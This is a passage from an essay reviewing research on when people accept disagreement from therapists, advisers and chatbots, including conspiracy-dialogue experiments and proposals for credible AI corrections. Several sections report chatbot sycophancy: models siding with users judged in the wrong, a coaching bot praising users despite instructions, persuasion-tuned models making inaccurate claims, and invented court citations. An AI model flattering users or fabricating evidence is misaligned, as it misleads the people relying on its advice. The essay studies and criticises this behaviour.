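Understanding the client may matter more than technique. In an earlier study of behavioural therapy for drinkers, three supervisors watched nine counsellors and ranked them by empathy. The ranking correlated with how well clients were doing, at 0.82 after six months and 0.51 after two years. Nine counsellors are too few for a precise figure, but outcomes differed much more between counsellors than between treatments.

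The rules of motivational interviewing, which discourage warnings and uninvited advice, can also hinder counsellors. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Congruence/genuineness* describes a study of addiction counsellors in which those with good social skills engaged their clients more deeply when they broke these rules. The researchers thought clients could tell the counsellors were saying what they really felt. After parole officers took a two-day course in motivational interviewing, observers rated them as less genuine, and the officers said the new approach felt unnatural. So a blunt warning can help if it comes from someone who clearly means well, though the first study measured only clients' engagement, not their recovery.

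The same commentary summarises a review by Kolden and colleagues of therapists' *genuineness*, meaning being sincere with clients and not hiding behind a professional role. Across 21 estimates from 1,192 clients, the correlation between genuineness and outcome was 0.23. In four studies of outpatient mental health clinics, it was only 0.06. No randomised trial has tested whether genuineness causes better outcomes, and therapists may find it easier to be themselves with clients who are improving.

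The woman's friend could borrow from motivational interviewing by asking how many loaves a day the bakery would have to sell to cover the rent, and letting the woman work it out. But the method makes bad advice easier to accept as well as good advice. A counsellor talking to a heavy drinker has an outcome in mind and is nearly always right to want it, while the friend may be wrong about the bakery. The café owner across the road could ask the same gentle questions and lead the woman to talk herself out of a good plan.

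### Fees and personal disclosures

Therapists have long argued that clients need to pay. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Paying for Psychotherapy*, Freud held that patients don't value a treatment more if the fee is very low. The evidence doesn't support charging for this reason. In *Does paying a fee for psychotherapy alter the effectiveness of treatment?*, Yoken and Berman (1984) compared clients who paid for a session with clients who didn't. Those who hadn't paid reported less distress afterwards. In *Third-Party Payment and the Outcome of Psychotherapy*, Yoken and Berman (1987) used a grant to pay the fees of a randomly chosen group at a low-cost treatment centre. These clients did about as well as those who paid for themselves.

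Both studies varied the client's stake, not the therapist's. In the first, the therapists didn't know who was paying. Nobody seems to have tested what would happen if therapists lost money when their clients failed to improve.

Therapists can also take a small personal risk by revealing something about themselves. Hill and colleagues describe a client who was sure that her therapist couldn't understand her struggle with drugs. When she asked whether he had ever tried any, he said he had. She was shocked, but then felt closer to him and respected him more. Disclosures like this may help with rapport, according to a meta-analysis of experiments, *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* (2014). But in a study of 52 pairs of clients and therapists at a university counselling centre, *How therapist self-disclosure relates to alliance and outcomes*, the number of disclosures did not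 correlate significantly with either the alliance or the outcome. Clients did have fewer symptoms after disclosures that made the therapist seem human than after those that expressed appreciation.

Clients seem to respond to whether the therapist understands them, cares how things go for them and leaves the decision to them. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, fits this, since the alliance was better when the therapist came across as empathic and genuine. Nothing in this evidence suggests that clients look for a therapist who would suffer if the advice were wrong. Of the five kinds of stake, what they respond to is closest to a relationship, a stake that depends on what the hearer believes.

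### Empathy without effort

If what counts is the client's belief that the therapist cares, a chatbot that seems caring might be able to challenge people as a therapist does. But the psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that a chatbot can't convey what matters about empathy, however good its words are. People have limited time and attention, so when someone gives them to us, we learn that we matter to that person. A chatbot gives everyone the same attention without giving anything up.

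This is a signalling argument, and it meets the condition described earlier. An evening of listening is a smaller sacrifice for a friend who cares than for a bored acquaintance, so it can be good evidence of caring. Paid therapists are a problem for this argument, because the client buys the hour and the therapist would have spent it on somebody anyway. Perry could answer that a therapist paid to sit there still has to make an effort to listen. But that effort shows only that the listener cares, not that she is right about the rent.

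In 2025 Matan Rubin, Perry and their colleagues published nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. A language model wrote replies to participants about their emotional experiences, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. If they suspected that the person had used AI, they rated the reply lower. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and much less from those that showed understanding. A correction is mostly explanation, so people may discount it less than sympathy when they know it comes from a machine. This is a guess, because the replies in these experiments comforted people and did not contradict them.

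A trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, also from 2025, is weaker counterevidence than it first seems. They gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more among the users than among those waiting, and the users rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as other people rate theirs with human therapists. But nobody in the trial had a human therapist, so the comparison was with ratings from other studies. Also, two of the three parts of an alliance are agreement on goals and agreement on tasks, which a person can have with a chatbot without thinking that it cares.

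Therabot drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists question their clients' gloomy or fearful thoughts, so it probably challenged its users to some extent. The trial can't show whether this helped, because every user had the same chatbot. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that mostly comforts or one that also challenges, as the 1993 study did with two styles of counselling. Experiments outside therapy have come closer to this design.

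Some clinicians think chatbots comfort people too much. In Psychiatric Times' *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), three professors of psychiatry accept that validation can help people with milder problems, but warn that it can be extremely dangerous for people with severe ones, such as delusions. They want chatbots to help those patients test their beliefs against reality. At a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point about everyone else. She thinks it is healthy that other people disagree with us, even though it annoys us, and said that with a chatbot "there's no one who cares about you" on the other side of the screen.

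On the same panel, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked whether anybody would refuse a chatbot that kept them to their own long-term goals. Keeping people to their goals may be the part of an alliance that a chatbot can offer most honestly. If a man tells a chatbot in January that he wants to drink less, it has a good reason to raise the subject in March, and it doesn't need to pretend to be worried about him. This would be much harder with a patient who has a delusion, because he may not agree that there is anything to work on.

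## Reasons that can be checked, and people contradicted by chatbots

People sometimes change their minds about something they never agreed to discuss, if they can check the reason for themselves. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published a counterexample found by computer: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The computer had nothing at stake and Euler was one of the greatest mathematicians in history, but anyone can confirm by hand that he was wrong.

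An objection to a business plan can usually be checked only in part. Suppose the bakery's rent is $5,200 a month, it opens 26 days a month, and the woman makes $2 on each loaf after paying for ingredients and power. She has to sell 100 loaves a day just to cover the rent. She can check that sum whether it came from her friend, a chatbot or the café owner across the road. But whether 100 people a day will want her bread is a forecast, and for that she still depends on somebody's judgment.

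The adviser's stake matters much less when she can check the calculation. Suppose a careless adviser gets 30% of such calculations wrong and a careful one gets 5% wrong. If she catches 90% of the mistakes and never faults a correct calculation, 4% of the careless adviser's calculations that pass her check will be wrong, compared with 0.5% of the careful adviser's. If she catches only half of the mistakes, the figures are 18% and 3%, so she still has a good reason to prefer the careful adviser.

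### Why silence becomes suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that an adviser with a strong interest in the outcome may still reveal everything he knows if he can prove it. Suppose the woman is thinking of buying a bakery from a retiring baker. As far as she knows, his weekly takings could be any amount from $0 to $10,000, all equally likely. He wants her to think they are high. He can show her his records or keep them to himself, but he can't alter them.

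If she learned nothing from his silence, she would assume takings of $5,000. But then every baker who took more than $5,000 would show his records, and the silent ones would average $2,500. Bakers who took between $2,500 and $5,000 would then do better to show theirs too, which would bring the average of the silent ones down to $1,250. This continues until only a baker with no takings has nothing to gain by showing his records. The woman should therefore assume that a baker who won't show his records had no takings.

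The oven supplier described earlier could convey nothing once his interest was strong enough, because he could offer only his word. The baker's interest is as strong as it could be, but she still learns his takings from his records. She doesn't need him to care about his reputation. But penalties often still matter, since one reason he can't alter the records may be that forging accounts is a crime.

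The argument also requires her to know that he has records. Suppose one baker in five has lost them and can't prove it. A baker with poor takings can now hide among the unlucky ones. He stays silent if his takings are below some cut, and the cut must equal the average takings of everyone who stays silent. With takings measured from 0 to 1,

cut = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × cut × cut/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × cut),

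which gives a cut of about 0.31. Bakers who take less than about $3,100 a week can keep quiet, and she will credit them all with $3,100. If half of all bakers had lost their records, the cut would rise to about $4,100.

Genuine evidence can mislead if the adviser selects it. Suppose the baker's weekly takings are equally likely to fall anywhere between $4,000 and $8,000, and he shows her the best of the last twelve weeks. On average, that week's takings will be about $7,700, when a typical week brings in $6,000. She can protect herself by asking for all twelve, and a refusal would be suspicious. Protecting herself is harder when a chatbot lists five true facts against her plan, because she doesn't know how many facts in favour of the plan it left out.

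A chatbot also fits the theory badly because it can produce a reason for almost anything on request, and some of its evidence may be invented, like the court decisions in the New York lawyers' brief. Its reasons therefore give little cause to trust it until somebody has checked them.

### Conspiracy theories

The best-known case of chatbots changing people's minds concerns conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Participants first described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. The model, which had been instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong, then replied to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

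The evidence might have persuaded people, they might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or a patient conversation might have made them less defensive. If they deferred because the machine seemed neutral, having nothing at stake would help an adviser who disagrees.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the explanations by removing one ingredient at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults rated how sure they were that their theory was true, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with GPT-4. They started at about 82 on average. The main versions of the conversation had these effects:

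| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original method) | 10.9 points |
| Told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told it to be as brief as it could, which halved its replies | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told it to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

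In the last version, the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm such beliefs do. Contradicting people without evidence had about a third of the usual effect. None of the other changes made a detectable difference, but each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. So the warning may have slightly reduced the effect without the researchers detecting it.

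The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, included a control group who talked to the chatbot about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in the theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for people who had the full conversation. Among people who received a single message written for them, with no chance to reply, belief fell by 11.8 points. So the back-and-forth may help a little, but most of the effect doesn't require it.

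These are large effects for a short conversation, but most people still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who first thought it more likely true than false, 17% thought it more likely false after the full conversation in the first experiment, and 23% did in the second.

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But when Costello and colleagues combined their data with data from the 2024 experiments, they found that the conversation still reduced belief by about 11 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average. The chatbot's apparent neutrality may have contributed, but it can't have been the main cause.

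*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people that directly tested whether the messenger matters. It reports that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. This fits the evidence on advice about numbers, though here too the supposed human was only a stranger on a screen.

The method has also worked on harder subjects. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) applied it to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about events that were still developing, when there is presumably less evidence to offer.

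Some psychologists expect evidence to fail when a belief ties someone to a community. In Nautilus, Kerem Oktar argues that people won't readily give up a belief if they would lose the approval of their family or political group by doing so. The 2026 experiments give this only weak support. Among people who said that most of those close to them shared the theory, the conversation reduced belief by about 7 points more than the control conversation. That is less than the average of 13 points, but the trend across all participants was too weak to distinguish from chance.

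### Facts that people accept without checking

Participants could have looked up what the chatbot told them, but the experiments didn't require it. Most were probably persuaded because the facts sounded right and answered the reasons they had given. If so, the experiments show that people respond to reasons, not that they check them. A false reason that sounded equally good might have worked as well.

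Other research suggests this danger is real. *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning from an AI 73% of the time and overruled it only 20% of the time. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when their messages included many factual claims, but the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, probably because a model told to give more facts runs out of accurate ones.

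So the number of facts in an objection affects how readily people accept it, but only the accuracy of those facts makes it credible. A chatbot that gave the woman twelve statistics about failed bakeries might persuade her more than one that gave her two, even if half of the twelve were wrong.

People may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Talking to an AI about an item improved their accuracy by 21% on average. Participants were probably right to accept the chatbot's corrections, since the researchers had already removed the items it misjudged. But the corrections didn't teach them to judge new items alone, and by the fourth week they were 15% less accurate at this than they had been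 at the start.

### Opinions about policy

On political questions, chatbots that disagree have had less obvious effects. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and remain respectful. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

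The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. Each answered about 53% of general-knowledge questions correctly. The researchers then had a simulated user repeatedly push for wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the strongly agreeable one with 9%.

Next, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss proposals for stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a scale from 1 to 5, the objective version averaged 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the ordinary one. It also got the lowest ratings for respectfulness. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it, because the instructions changed both. Participants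 never saw the accuracy tests, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate adviser.

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this rate hardly differed between the four versions. On average, they became more confident with every version, and the averages didn't differ significantly. But confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and only 4% of those with the ordinary one, a difference the averages don't show. The evidence for this difference became weaker once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

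Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in an experiment with 482 adults. People became more confident when a chatbot agreed with them, but their confidence did not fall significantly when it challenged them. Challenges may still have an effect. For example, if an experiment measured a fall of 3 points with a margin of error of 4, the true fall could be as large as 7 points, or there could be none.

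Some people hold their original view more strongly after a chatbot argues against it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment in which two chatbots gave the same accurate facts about defence spending. One argued for less spending and the other for more, and each framed the facts in terms of particular values. A third of conservatives hardened their position after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, and more than half of liberals did so after talking to the one that argued for increases. The study was exploratory and covered a single issue. Its chatbots gave accurate facts, as the conspiracy chatbot did, but those facts didn't settle how much a country ought to spend on defence.

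People can also take disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with the adviser. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three other experiments, in which people tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them as long as events were going as they expected, often because they assumed it was malfunctioning. If the woman has found a good shop and her bank has approved the loan, she may think a chatbot that says the plan will fail is broken.

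### Quarrels and relationships

People also commonly ask chatbots about personal problems, and the chatbots often agree too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models said 51% of the time that the writer was not at fault. According to the version in *Science* (Cheng, 2026), when responding to general requests for advice, models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did.

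In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 804 participants read about a quarrel in which most people thought the writer was wrong, imagine being the writer, and read an answer from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read a flattering answer rated themselves about 2 points more in the right than those who read a critical one. They were also 1.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise put things right.

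In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.0 and 0.5 points. Perhaps people are harder to influence about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. In both experiments, participants preferred the flattering chatbot.

Both experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no group that got neither, so they can't show whether the flattery made people surer of themselves or the criticism made them less sure. The findings of Atamer, Pinto and colleagues suggest that flattery may account for more of the difference. What the chatbot said about people's behaviour seems to have mattered more than its tone. Fortune (2026) reports that when the researchers kept the content and made the delivery more neutral,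 the results didn't change. That doesn't conflict with the research on drinkers, because a neutral tone is very different from a confrontational one.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart (2026) separated liking a chatbot from thinking hard about what it says. In the experiment, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated what they thought, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

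People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to come back. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their ideas further. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on enjoyment and thinking as the validating one. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured signs of effort, not whether anybody made a better decision. Someone can write a long and thoughtful reply defending a bad idea. Still, the result resembles Nemeth's finding that sincere dissent makes people think more widely, whether or not they agree with it.

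Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which users wanted more challenge and correction from AI, even though chatbots were far less likely than social media to make them doubt their beliefs. What people say they want in general seems to differ from what they enjoy when the subject is their own behaviour.

### Following a chatbot's advice

Even so, many people say they follow chatbots' advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

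The figure is less impressive than it looks, because 60% of the control group also said they had followed advice. Both figures are self-reported. But participants followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The share who said they had followed advice rose from 74% to 78% when the chatbot knew personal details about them. People who discussed their problems were no better off in the long run than those who talked about hobbies, so their acceptance of the advice is not evidence that it was good.

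Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of those 449 said they had followed its advice on a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

Most of this advice probably wasn't disagreement, since someone who asks how to sleep better has no plan to defend. Even a chatbot instructed to disagree may not do it. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed 17,930 turns from a trial of a GPT-4o program that helped people reflect on their careers. Its instructions were to avoid flattery and challenge people gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

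The program's users nevertheless ended the trial less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. Survey respondents gave each decision once, while the program repeated a question when someone hesitated, and the people who got the most repeats ended up the most doubtful. They may have been the most doubtful to begin with, since hesitation triggered the repeats. But the trial raises the possibility that a chatbot can weaken someone's confidence in a plan without giving any reason against it.

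### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different kinds of question involved. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and the chatbot can usually draw on more of the evidence than the believer can. Someone who opposes a four-day week may already know the main arguments and weigh them differently. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side's account. If it sides with the other person, the user may have good reason to give its verdict little weight, because she knows more about the quarrel.

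So when a chatbot fails to change someone's mind, that person may not have been wrong. If a conspiracy theory is false, believing it less brings a person closer to the truth. No such standard exists for how much to spend on defence, and two sensible people can disagree about whether to ring a friend first after an argument. The woman's bakery falls in between. A chatbot may know more than she does about typical rents and failure rates, while she knows more about the street and how hard she is willing to work.

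The experiments also measured different things. The conspiracy studies admitted only people who believed a theory, most of whom began near the top of the scale, so their belief had plenty of room to fall. They then measured belief in the exact statement that the chatbot had argued against. Naveed and Fain counted any change of opinion, in either direction, and their objective chatbot didn't have to argue against participants it judged to be right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes switching sides from holding the same view more or less strongly. The conspiracy chatbot got about one person in five to switch sides, and its average effect on strength of belief was large. Liking a chatbot, trusting it and wanting to return to it are separate outcomes, since people can accept a correction and resent whoever gave it.

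Conversation length explains less than one might expect. A single message had most of the effect of a full conversation about a conspiracy theory, and halving the chatbot's replies did not detectably reduce the effect. The policy discussions averaged between three and four exchanges, close to the chatbot's three replies in the first conspiracy experiment. But nearly all these conversations took place in one sitting. A person who hears an unwelcome view from the same chatbot every week for a year might come to respect the chatbot or stop using it.

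### What no experiment seems to have varied

These studies varied what the chatbot said, how it said it and whether people thought it was human. No published experiment seems to have varied what a chatbot or its developer stands to lose if the advice is wrong, and then measured whether this makes people more likely to accept its disagreement. The closest tests concern motives to persuade rather than penalties for error. Warning people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, and in the index-fund experiment, neither did disclosing the bank's interest.

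Three papers discuss who gets blamed for advice, but none shows that people believe an adviser more because it could be blamed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people gave substantial weight to an AI's recommendations while holding it less morally responsible than a human. In an experiment described by *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who judged someone for following generous advice gave a human adviser an average responsibility score of 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0, a very small difference. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI corrected a human adviser. The pattern of trust suggested that people still held the human responsible, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they did.

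A developer could test this directly by promising half of its users $100 if a piece of advice proved wrong and promising the others nothing. Some of the advice would rest on sums that users could check, and the rest on the chatbot's judgment alone. If the promise made users more willing to accept advice only when they couldn't check it, that would suggest they treat a stake as a substitute for checking. But the result wouldn't show that the promise made the advice more credible unless the promise also led the developer to give better advice.

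## Designing AI systems whose corrections deserve acceptance

The aim should be for users to accept a chatbot's corrections when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. A developer could get users to accept more corrections by making the chatbot more persuasive, but this helps only when the corrections are right.

Suppose 100 people ask an AI system to check their answers to a tax question, and 30 of the answers are wrong. The system objects to 24 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. Anyone who accepts an objection switches to the system's answer, which corrects a wrong answer but makes a right one wrong.

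| Objections that people accept | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of all | 14.4 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| 90% of all | 21.6 | 6.3 | 15.3 |
| All | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 80% of right ones, 20% of wrong ones | 19.2 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Persuasion alone can't raise the net gain above 17, even if people accept every objection. People who can tell good objections from bad do slightly better, even though they reject a fifth of the good ones. Their advantage grows if spoiling a correct answer is worse than leaving a wrong one in place. If spoiling an answer did four times as much harm as fixing one did good, people who accepted every objection would have a net loss of 4, while the discerning ones would still gain 13.6.

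In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted 64% of the system's right corrections and 35% of its wrong ones. By the same counts, the system alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every correction. They would have scored slightly higher than that if they had accepted 80% of the right corrections and 20% of the wrong ones.

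### Grounds that users can check

A chatbot faces no penalty for being wrong, but if it shows the basis for a correction, such as a link to the relevant tax rule, the user can catch a mistake that a penalty might have prevented.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged a chatbot's claims about data. When the claims linked to the steps of analysis behind them, people judged correct claims to be more accurate and wrong ones less accurate. Showing the program code instead did less to expose wrong claims, presumably because the code was harder to follow.

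But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources an AI gives them, and even those who do can be misled. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the system's answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted 77% of right corrections, compared with 34% when they thought none did. For wrong corrections, the figures were 65% and 8%. There were only 48 wrong corrections, and the physicians may have judged the sources more favorably when they already found the answer convincing. Still, the results suggest that a source that seems to support a mistake can mislead even experts.

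Explanations without sources have a mixed record. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but didn't measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems that they mostly couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The published results imply these rates of acceptance:

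| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues favour giving arguments for both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so the drop from 53% to 47% could be due to chance, and people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall. But the idea is easy to try. A chatbot that tells the woman her bakery will fail could also give the best reason to think it won't.

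Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People agreed with 89% of right predictions and recovered from 48% of wrong ones when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 63% and 28% when they saw only the prediction. Perhaps people could follow an argument about an LSAT question and notice where it went wrong, but couldn't do so with advanced physics.

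*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) works out the proposal, mentioned earlier, that important claims should need a certificate. In its example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a minister acted corruptly in leasing out oil reserves. The system scores the evidence from 0 to 1 and may answer yes only if it can show that the score is at least 0.7. Early in the scandal, it can show only that the score is between 0.42 and 0.81, so it has to answer "Undetermined" and give a reason, such as too little public evidence or too little computing time. When it gives a verdict, auditors can check the calculation and the records behind it.

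Mathematics comes closest to this ideal, because proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. Elsewhere the scheme would be expensive, and Jülich accepts that the system would often abstain. A company could also narrow the system's scope or cut its computing budget to avoid awkward questions, so Jülich wants outsiders to audit those settings. A certificate shows only that a claim meets the published standard, so auditors could certify a mistake if the standard is bad.

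### A published record

A record of a chatbot's past accuracy could partly substitute for a reputation. It should cover a single model version, for the reasons given earlier, and a single subject, since a model that is accurate about tax law may be inaccurate about rents.

Users probably can't rely on their own experience instead. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines cases in which an AI contradicted people who were almost certain of their view and they hardly moved, presumably because they thought it had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, they changed their estimate 11% of the time, compared with 22% in other cases. But when the researchers compared each person's responses with that same person's responses in other cases and controlled for the AI's recommendation, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point. Most of the gap arose because some people were more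 stubborn in general, not because they had learned something about the AI.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough. The tax system objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and 77% of its objections are right. If accountants use it and only 5 in 100 of their answers are wrong, it will object to 4 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones for every 100 answers, so only about 30% of its objections will be right. Accountants need to know both objection rates and roughly how often they make mistakes.

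For business plans, a developer could compile such a record only from plans that somebody carried out.

### Confidence that means something

Unlike a doctor, a chatbot has no licence to lose over bad advice, but its stated confidence can still be informative if it is *calibrated*. That means, for example, that 80% of the corrections it calls 80% certain are right.

Even calibrated confidence can be useless. If the tax system reported 77% confidence in every objection, it would be calibrated, but nobody could tell which objections to accept. Suppose instead that it reports 95% confidence in 20 objections, of which 19 are right, and 45% confidence in the other 11, of which 5 are right. People who accept only the first 20 will fix 19 errors and spoil one right answer, for a net gain of 18, compared with 17 if they accepted all 31.

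People don't seem to use confidence figures well. In the LSAT experiment, showing the AI's probabilities made people warier of right and wrong predictions alike. Agreement with right predictions fell from 62.5% to 55%, recovery from wrong ones rose from 27.5% to 35%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions.

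Wording may have a similar effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Relying less on the answers helps only if the model sounds unsure mainly when it is wrong.

### Holding a position until there is a reason to change it

A friend who sticks to an unwelcome opinion loses a pleasant evening to the argument. A chatbot loses nothing by persisting, but its persistence can still be informative if it changes its answer for good reasons and not because the user is annoyed.

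Pushback alone is poor evidence that the chatbot is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that real users pushed back against 19.3% of an assistant's disagreements when another language model judged the assistant correct, and 23.8% when it judged the assistant incorrect. When the assistant agreed with them, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. At the rates for disagreements, if a user pushes back against one of the tax system's objections, the chance that the objection is right falls only from 77% to 74%. If the user says she already paid the tax in March, the system has a much better reason to reconsider.

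Naveed and Fain tested an "objective" chatbot that was instructed to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Under pressure, it kept far more of its correct answers than the ordinary version did, but users' wishes still influenced it. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the chatbot's feedback became more positive in 65% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 95% for the ordinary version.

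The rule has drawbacks. The tax system would also stick to its seven mistaken objections until somebody explained what was wrong with them, and people who know the right answer can't always say how they know it. Users would also have a reason to invent evidence.

### A warranty from the developer

A developer could take on a direct penalty for error by promising to pay when a correction is wrong. Some tax software makers already make a similar promise for calculation errors.

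Suppose a developer's warranty pays $100 for each wrong objection. The tax system is wrong in 7 of its 31 objections, so its warranty would cost about $23 per objection. The warranty would cost $50 per objection for a system that was wrong half the time. If each objection that users believe is worth $30 to a developer, only the better system's developer can afford the warranty, which meets the condition for an honest signal described earlier. Users also know about a warranty before they decide whether to believe an objection, but most don't hear about a lawsuit until after the harm.

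But a warranty pays out only if someone can establish that the correction was wrong. A tax office may settle that for tax advice, but no one can show that a bakery that never opened would have succeeded. If the woman ignores the chatbot and thrives, she has no loss for the developer to compensate. A developer could therefore offer a generous warranty on discouraging advice at almost no cost, so the offer would be very little evidence that the advice is good. A warranty that covered only corrections would also give the developer a reason to train its model not to correct people.

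### Acknowledging the user's view

A chatbot could borrow from motivational interviewing by showing that it understands the user's view before it disagrees, which partly makes up for not having a relationship with the user. It might tell the woman that it sees why she wants the corner shop, since the school next door would bring in parents every morning, and then explain that she would still need 100 sales a day to cover the rent.

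If the chatbot describes her reasons correctly when it acknowledges her view, she also gets a little evidence that its objection doesn't rest on a misunderstanding of her plan.

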